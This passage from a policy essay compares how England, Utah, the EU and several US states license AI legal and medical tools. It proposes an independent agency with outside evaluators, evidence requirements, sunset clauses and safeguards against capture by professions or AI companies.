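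Garfield helps businesses pursue unpaid debts through the small claims court, and it needed permission because this work comes close to the conduct of litigation. In spring 2025 the SRA authorised it as the first law firm in England and Wales to deliver its services through AI. The regulator asked how the firm would check its work, keep information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented material. The system may not propose case law, because language models are especially likely to invent it, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable, and the firm must carry insurance.

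A careful licensing board might have set similar conditions, but the SRA had nothing to gain by refusing approval. The conditions also suited the product, because small debt claims follow a routine and involve at most £10,000, and Garfield's founders included a solicitor who knew what the regulator would ask. We can infer little from this case about how the SRA would treat a proposal to have a general chatbot conduct a custody dispute.

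Independence has not made the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) a good regulator in every respect. In 2023 it closed Axiom Ince, a law firm from which some £60 million of clients' money had gone missing. The next year, a review for the Legal Services Board found that the SRA had not acted adequately or effectively. Keeping competitors out of the decision removed one cause of bad regulation but left ordinary ones, such as slow investigations and missed warnings. However, the Board, which oversees the SRA, commissioned the review and published the criticism, which seldom happens to an American licensing board.

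### Utah's court and its legal sandbox

In August 2020 Utah's supreme court began letting companies apply to offer legal services that its rules would otherwise forbid, such as services from firms owned by non-lawyers, or legal help from software or trained non-lawyers. A new Office of Legal Services Innovation assessed the risk of each application and advised the court, which made the decision. Approved companies then reported their services and any complaints, and those with higher risk reported more often. This scheme is separate from the state AI office that let Doctronic renew prescriptions.

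Participants in Utah's program delivered tens of thousands of services in the first few years and reported roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. That rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one service in 100 contains a serious mistake, and one in 50 affected clients notices and complains. The office would then record one complaint for every 5,000 services, even though 50 of those clients had received seriously bad help. The court would learn more from an audit of finished work. Utah also had no comparable figure for ordinary lawyers, so even an accurate rate of harm would have been hard to judge.

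The court narrowed the sandbox in 2024. Many participants were law firms that wanted outside investors, or companies with a national business, and it was not obvious that poor people in Utah benefited much from them. The new criteria required participants to show that they would reach people whose legal needs lawyers were not meeting. The number of authorised companies fell from about forty to about a dozen.

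The complaint rate did not justify such a cut. The court's aim of serving people without lawyers is fair, but a company that sells cheaper wills to people who could have paid a lawyer also helps its customers, and lawyers have the most to lose from that company. The justices don't compete with it, but they hear from lawyers far more often than from its customers.

### Proof before the rule in Europe

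A 2018 European Union directive requires governments to assess whether a rule is proportionate before they adopt or change it, if the rule restricts entry to a regulated profession or how its members work. Governments had until July 2020 to put the directive into national law. They must identify a public interest, such as protecting patients or clients, and purely economic reasons don't qualify. They must also consider the nature of the risk, whether existing law on product safety or consumer protection already deals with it, and whether a milder measure, such as protecting only a title, would be enough.

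The assessor must also consider technology that changes the knowledge gap between customers and professionals. The argument that a patient can't judge quality is weaker if she can have a second program check the first one's diagnosis. The government must support its reasons with evidence, quantitative where possible, and keep the rule under review after adopting it. People affected by the rule must be able to challenge it in a national court. Germany also applies the test to professional chambers' rules, the nearest German equivalent of an American board's regulations.

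A government that wanted to reserve AI-drafted contracts for lawyers would have to say how often the programs produce harmful contracts and why a warning or an insurance requirement would not be enough. A profession's argument that contracts are complicated would no longer suffice.

The directive is weaker than it sounds. It requires an objective and independent assessment, but each country chooses who carries it out, which may be the ministry that wants the rule. It doesn't require countries to review older restrictions, so it would not have helped Smartlaw, whose dispute concerned a German statute from the previous decade. Several countries wrote the directive into their own law late or incompletely, and the European Commission opened proceedings against a number of them. A government that complies can still reach the answer it started with, but it has to publish reasons that courts and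 rivals can challenge.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who advises | Who reviews | Evidence required | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Licensing board | Public commenters | Division in the governor's office; rules only | Harm, alternatives, effect on prices and access | 9 of 95 rules rejected by November 2021 |
| Mississippi | Licensing board | Commission's staff | Governor, secretary of state and attorney general; rules only | Impact assessment, since June 2021 | Secretary of state opposed 4 of 62 rules |
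| Ohio | Licensing board | Experts, if the office consults them | Office under the governor; most actions, on referral | Legal authority, safety reasons, supporting evidence | No known totals |
| Georgia | Licensing board | Board's staff | Governor; all rules, other actions on appeal | None named in the statute | Approval did not end SmileDirectClub's suit |
| Connecticut consumer boards | Commissioner | Licensing board | Courts, on appeal | Commissioner must explain the decision | No known totals |
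| North Carolina | Licensing board | Public commenters | Rules Review Commission; rules only | Legal authority and procedure | Dental office rule rejected; four reform bills failed |
| England and Wales | Solicitors Regulation Authority | Law Society, among others | Legal Services Board, for changes to rules | Applicant's safeguards | Garfield authorised; serious failure over Axiom Ince |
| Utah legal sandbox | State supreme court | Innovation office | No outside body | Risk assessment, then reports on services and complaints | Few complaints; entry narrowed in 2024 |
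| EU directive | National government or legislature | Professions and the public | National courts; European Commission | Risk, milder options, effects on customers | Late or incomplete adoption in several countries |

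## How could a state police AI tools without leaving the decision to their rivals?

None of the arrangements in Texas, Ohio, England or Utah makes full use of practitioners' knowledge while keeping their financial interests from influencing the decision. A state could get closer by combining measures that mostly exist somewhere already. People with no stake in the outcome would vote on AI tools, and they would have to publish evidence before restricting any.

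### An agency with no competitors on it

A licensing board should keep the power to discipline its own licensees. A doctor who prescribes carelessly endangers patients whether or not she uses software, and other doctors are well placed to judge her. A separate state agency should take over action against unlicensed products, and its decision-makers should neither practise an affected profession nor have money in an AI company. In North Carolina, an agency like this, rather than the dentists who were losing customers to salons, would have decided whether salons could whiten teeth.

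The legislature could make this change by amending its practice acts. FTC staff suggested appointing disinterested regulators as one way to avoid antitrust trouble. The statute should also say expressly that the agency may restrict software, which would end the argument over whether verbs such as "diagnosing" cover a program. In most states, the supreme court would need to set up the agency for legal tools.

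Boards could still get around the agency by suspending doctors who use a tool. The statute should bar boards from punishing a licensee merely for using a tool the agency permits, much as Utah's contract protected Doctronic's physicians. A board could still discipline a doctor who ignored the tool's warnings, but if that might drive the tool off the market, an official from outside the profession should review the case. In the review that the FTC's staff describe for disciplinary cases, the official reads the board's record, adds to it if necessary, judges the merits afresh and writes a decision.

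A company also needs protection from other people who might sue it, because, as Bednarz and colleagues point out, a promise like Colorado's is no defence in a civil suit. A statute could make the agency's permission a defence against claims of unlicensed practice while still letting patients and clients sue over bad advice.

The agency's main cost would be salaries. If it had 12 staff at $150,000 each, a state of 6 million people would pay $1.8 million a year, or 30 cents per resident. Several small states could share one agency. Taxpayers should fund it, because an agency that relied on fees from AI companies would have a reason to keep those companies in business.

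### Advice without a vote

Boards and professional associations would advise the agency in writing, and the agency would publish their advice and hold a public hearing. Practitioners would have no vote. The agency would send each proposal to the relevant board at least 30 days before deciding, which Utah failed to do, and would have to answer specific warnings with reasons. It could not simply adopt the board's advice every time, because a court might then decide that practitioners controlled the agency in practice.

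An industry can also capture a regulator through written advice, by burying officials in technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let an industry control what regulators know.

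However, the study counted citations and did not test whether officials acted on them. Other research it summarises finds that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influence final federal rules. Tran and colleagues also left out very short submissions, about 80 percent of which came from individuals, so a patient's one-paragraph comment about running out of pills would not have been counted.

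An agency that relied on comments would have the same blind spot, so it should also survey a random sample of the tool's users. The survey would cost money, and practitioners might put less effort into advice when they can't vote on the result. But Utah's medical board, which has only an advisory role, still studied Doctronic and objected in detail.

### Evidence before a restriction

The agency should have to describe what harm a tool does and how often. It should also have to compare the tool with human practitioners doing the same work and with what users would do if they had neither, and explain why a milder rule would not be enough. The North Carolina bar named no injured customer in its letter to LegalZoom, and Utah's medical board held a program to a standard that many clinics don't meet. These requirements would have exposed both gaps.

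A legislature can impose these duties on its own agency, as the European Union's directive does on national governments. The evidence would also help the state defend a restriction against a free-speech challenge.

The agency could choose from many milder rules. It could ban false titles, require the tool to disclose that it is software, or make it pass difficult cases to a person. Bednarz and colleagues add insurance, refunds, a chance to correct a fault before any penalty, and an orderly way to close a service so that its users aren't stranded. People will still disagree about which legal matters the tools should handle. Most of the group that worked on Colorado's policy wanted to exclude matters that could lead to jail or affect a child's safety or custody, but a minority thought people's need for help in those areas was too great. Measuring how parents without lawyers fare with and without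 a program would help settle the disagreement.

Sending every case to a person may not be a safe compromise. Public Citizen warns that doctors under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the software recommends. A doctor who approves 120 renewals an hour spends an average of 30 seconds on each. Public Citizen wants records that show when clinicians reject a recommendation, which would help the agency tell whether they are actually reviewing the cases.

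Comparing a tool's error rate with that of practitioners is the hardest part of the design to carry out, because hardly anyone measures how often practitioners make mistakes. The agency would have to pay for that work, and some practitioners would resent it. Where nobody has good figures for either the tool or the practitioners, a small, monitored pilot is a better default than a ban or unlimited sale.

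### A second official and a deadline

A named official outside the agency should review the substance of each restriction and be able to veto or change it. Antitrust law probably wouldn't require this, since no competitors would sit on the agency. But if a court found that practitioners had controlled a decision in practice, the review would satisfy the active-supervision test. It would also check officials who ban a tool because they fear blame for its mistakes.

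The official would have 60 days, which is about how long a review takes in Texas. Any restriction she had not approved by then would fail, whereas Montana's law presumes approval when the official is silent. She would sign and publish her reasons. A necessary restriction could fail because she was ill or overworked, so the statute could allow her one 30-day extension if she published an explanation.

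### Who pays the evaluator

In Utah, the physicians who judged Doctronic's program worked for Doctronic. In a better pilot, neither the company nor the profession it competes with would choose or pay the evaluator. The pilot would also have an end date, a limit on the number of users and a requirement to report serious incidents within days.

The best evidence for this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The going price for an audit was often too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose half of 473 plants for a two-year trial in which each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent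 technicians made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely put readings below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to do this, and auditors who worked in both systems reported more honestly in the new one. The plants also cut their pollution. But the researchers tested the four changes together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the central pool, and a chimney's emissions are easier to check than a medical decision. Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment and rechecking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study.

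*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews similar evidence from other fields. In the studies it covers, car owners tended to choose lenient emissions testers, and inspectors of suppliers went easier on firms they had visited before. This is a reason to rotate evaluators, although a new one needs time to learn how a product works.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Companies could give technical advice and object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but could not vote on the choice. Professional associations should have only the same rights. One legal model is the fee that Congress requires listed companies to pay to support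 the body that oversees their auditors.

Suppose ten companies each run one pilot a year, and each pilot needs a $200,000 evaluation. Charging each company $200,000 would keep out most start-ups. If the companies together earn $50 million a year in the state, a 4 percent levy on that revenue would raise the $2 million needed, and a start-up with $500,000 in revenue would pay $20,000.

Some states have begun to build this market for evaluators. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn official recognition as AI evaluators, but it doesn't require any company to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of the largest AI developers for catastrophic risks. A state couldn't use either law to find out whether a renewal program was safe for patients with heart disease. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their system needs do not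 yet exist.

Incident reports are cheaper than evaluations and can be a useful warning. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted what later inspections found. But people differ in how readily they complain, so the evaluator should also examine a random sample of finished cases. The company would have to record what information the program used, what it recommended and what any human reviewer did, as Public Citizen recommends for medical tools. Keeping these records creates a privacy risk.

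### Restrictions that end and stops that start at once

A restriction should expire after two years unless the agency makes new findings about the current version of the tool. Otherwise it could outlast its evidence, as the American Medical Association's boycott of chiropractors did. Many statutes already have end dates. Permission should expire too. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation of one version should not carry over to the next, so a major update would need a new test before the agency's permission covered it.

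This would mean a lot of repeated work, and a company might withhold test data until the restriction expired. The statute could keep the restriction in force until the company handed the data over.

The agency also needs a way to act before it has finished collecting evidence. If it has credible evidence of a death or serious injury, or of a fault likely to cause one soon, it should be able to suspend the dangerous function immediately, but not the rest of the tool. The reviewing official would examine the suspension within seven days, and it would end after 30 days unless a judge extended it.

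Many states already let a medical board suspend a dangerous doctor's licence before a hearing, as long as the hearing follows quickly. A practitioner-run board would have trouble using the same power against a rival's product, because it would need state supervision first. An agency not run by competitors would avoid that problem. The threshold for emergency suspension is strict because boards have stretched the word "emergency" before, as Texas's medical board did against Teladoc.

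Stopping a useful tool can also hurt people. Suspending a program that handles 100,000 prescription renewals a year would turn away about 1,900 requests a week. The agency should plan for this, for example by arranging for pharmacists to give short emergency refills, as they already can in Utah.

### A tool that is safer on average

Suppose a state's clinicians renew 100,000 prescriptions a year and make a harmful error in 4 of every 1,000. A new program could take over all the renewals and would make a harmful error in 3 of every 1,000. Its errors cluster among patients with weak kidneys, whose doses may have to change as their kidneys get worse.

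| Patients | Renewals a year | Errors by clinicians | Errors by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak kidneys | 10,000 | 130 | 210 |
| Everyone else | 90,000 | 270 | 90 |
| All | 100,000 | 400 | 300 |

A medical board acting alone hears from doctors who have treated 15 kidney patients harmed by the program. The injuries are real, but nobody has to ask how many such patients the doctors have harmed themselves. The board bans the program, and the state goes back to 400 errors a year. Since no one supervised the decision, the company can bring an antitrust suit. If it wins some years later, the court will strike down the ban but is unlikely to design a better rule, so the program will return for everyone, with 300 errors a year.

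Now suppose a health commissioner with no medical practice must approve the ban. If the 15 injuries described in the board's file persuade her to approve it, the state has 400 errors a year, and the board is immune from antitrust suits. If she asks for the overall error rates, she learns that the program does better than clinicians and vetoes the ban. The state then has 300 errors a year, but kidney patients suffer 80 more errors than they would with clinicians. She has the power to replace the ban with a limit, and a careful commissioner would ask for error rates by type of patient, but the Supreme Court's four requirements for supervision don't oblige her to.

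The proposed agency receives the same complaints, along with written advice from kidney specialists that the program can't see patients' laboratory results. It asks its evaluator to check patients with weak kidneys separately. An ordinary pilot would probably miss the problem because it would include too few of them. Utah planned to have physicians check 1,250 renewals one by one, and in a pilot of that size only about 125 patients would have weak kidneys. The program would make two or three errors among them, and clinicians would make one or two.

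The evaluator instead runs the program on 4,000 past cases from this group and compares its decisions with the ones clinicians made at the time. Doctors from other states grade the decisions without knowing which came from the program. They find about 84 errors by the program and 52 by the clinicians, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

The agency therefore requires the program to pass kidney patients to a clinician and lets it handle everyone else. Errors fall to 220 a year, with 130 among kidney patients and 90 among the rest. That is 180 fewer than under a ban and 80 fewer than with no restriction.

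The limit works only if those patients can reach a clinician. If the company has to provide one, and each renewal takes five minutes of a doctor's time at $180 an hour, the 10,000 reviews cost $150,000, or $1.50 for each of the program's 100,000 requests. Without that requirement, some patients would run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. If more than 80 a year were seriously harmed as a result, kidney patients would be better off with the flawed program. The calculation also counts all errors as equally serious, which the agency would have to check.

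Two years later, the company has connected the program to laboratory records, and the program now makes 90 errors a year among kidney patients, compared with 130 for clinicians. Keeping the restriction would cause 40 extra errors a year. Because the restriction expires, the agency has to look at the new figures.

### Losing expertise and losing time

In the kidney example, specialists identified the risk and doctors graded the answers, but neither group decided whether a rival could stay in business. Using their expertise this way answers an objection practitioners will raise, that officials who have never treated a patient can't recognise a dangerous program. Grading without knowing who made each decision also reduces the effect of a shared professional outlook, which is difficult to remove in any other way.

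The agency would still need clinical staff to understand the advice. A doctor who keeps her licence would count as a market participant, so she could advise the agency but not take part in the final decision, though a retired doctor who has given up her licence could take part. Some knowledge would probably still be lost, because a board of working doctors may notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

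The process would also be slow. A restriction would take about six months, with 30 days for advice, 90 for evaluation and 60 for review. In the kidney example, leaving the program on sale for that time would cause about 40 more errors than an immediate limit. An immediate ban over the same period would cause about 90 more.

Those figures depend on the program being fairly good. If it erred in 12 cases per 1,000, six months of unrestricted sale would lead to 400 more errors than clinicians would have made. A cap of 5,000 renewals would limit the extra errors to 40, which is why new tools should start in small pilots.

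### Capture by AI companies

An agency that kept practitioners at a distance might come to depend on AI companies instead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects a central AI regulator to face pressure both from AI companies and from groups they threaten, including lawyers and the health care sector. This is another reason to keep practitioners as public advisers, since they have the motive and the knowledge to find faults that a company would prefer not to disclose.

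*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, conducted in early 2024, about the companies' influence in the United States. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas Stigler described industries that seek strict rules to keep out newcomers. In 15 interviews, experts described companies setting the agenda by steering which problems officials discussed and in what terms. In nine, they described companies managing information, for instance by disclosing little about how they trained their models.

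In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the methods of influence into 27 types and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. Ten examples involved people moving between government and the industry, and in four of those, public officials held a stake in a company while in office. The researchers chose articles about AI policy and did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any rule, but their examples suggest which conflicts a statute should cover.

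The agency should apply the same rules to AI companies as to practitioners. Its officials could not own shares in a company they regulate, work for one, or take a job with one for two years after leaving. Companies would give their advice in writing, publish who paid for any study they cited, and hold no private meetings about a pending decision. They would also have to give the agency their test results, including bad ones, for the evaluator to check. Large developers might support expensive conditions that smaller rivals couldn't meet, so the agency should estimate what each condition costs a small company.

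Disclosure rules alone are unlikely to be enough. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would do much to curb the industry's influence, and many saw no practical remedy for officials who simply admire technology executives. Wei and colleagues recommend that governments build their own technical staff. The ban on later jobs makes this harder, because an engineer who might earn far more at an AI company has to give up that option for two years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises a similar problem with evaluators, since excluding every expert with industry ties could leave too few qualified people. The agency could use such experts as advisers if it published their ties and kept them out of the decision.

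An office that exists to encourage AI is poorly suited to police AI tools. Utah's AI policy office negotiates waivers with companies and then judges whether the resulting pilots are going well. Public Citizen fairly objects that the office is not a medical licensing authority, but deferring to the medical board would return the decision to physicians.

A state could let its AI office recruit companies and help them apply, while the separate agency decides on their applications. Congress made a similar split in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Separation does not guarantee independence, since a governor who wants AI investment can pressure both bodies.

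### What no state has tried

No state has combined these parts, and there is little evidence for some of them. Random assignment and central payment worked for pollution audits as part of a package, but nobody has tested them on AI tools in medicine or law. No American licensing regulator seems to have been required to compare an AI tool with its own profession before restricting it. Officials without a practice to protect may not be much more lenient towards new tools, because they would still fear blame.

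The design suits a single-purpose product better than a general chatbot. An evaluator can test a renewal program on past renewals, but ChatGPT is harder to test because it answers questions on subjects as different as medicine, leases and grief. The agency could ban such a chatbot from claiming false credentials and require it to respond properly to users in crisis. Beyond that, the agency could investigate one kind of use at a time, starting where reports of serious harm were most common.

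Before moving any powers to a new agency, a state could test how differently the agency would decide cases from the existing boards. For a year, the agency would receive the same complaints about AI tools as the boards and write its own decision on each, without legal effect. The state would publish both sets of decisions and send the cases where they differed to an outside evaluator. If the boards and the agency nearly always agreed, the state could save the cost of a new agency and instead require its boards to publish the comparison with human practitioners.
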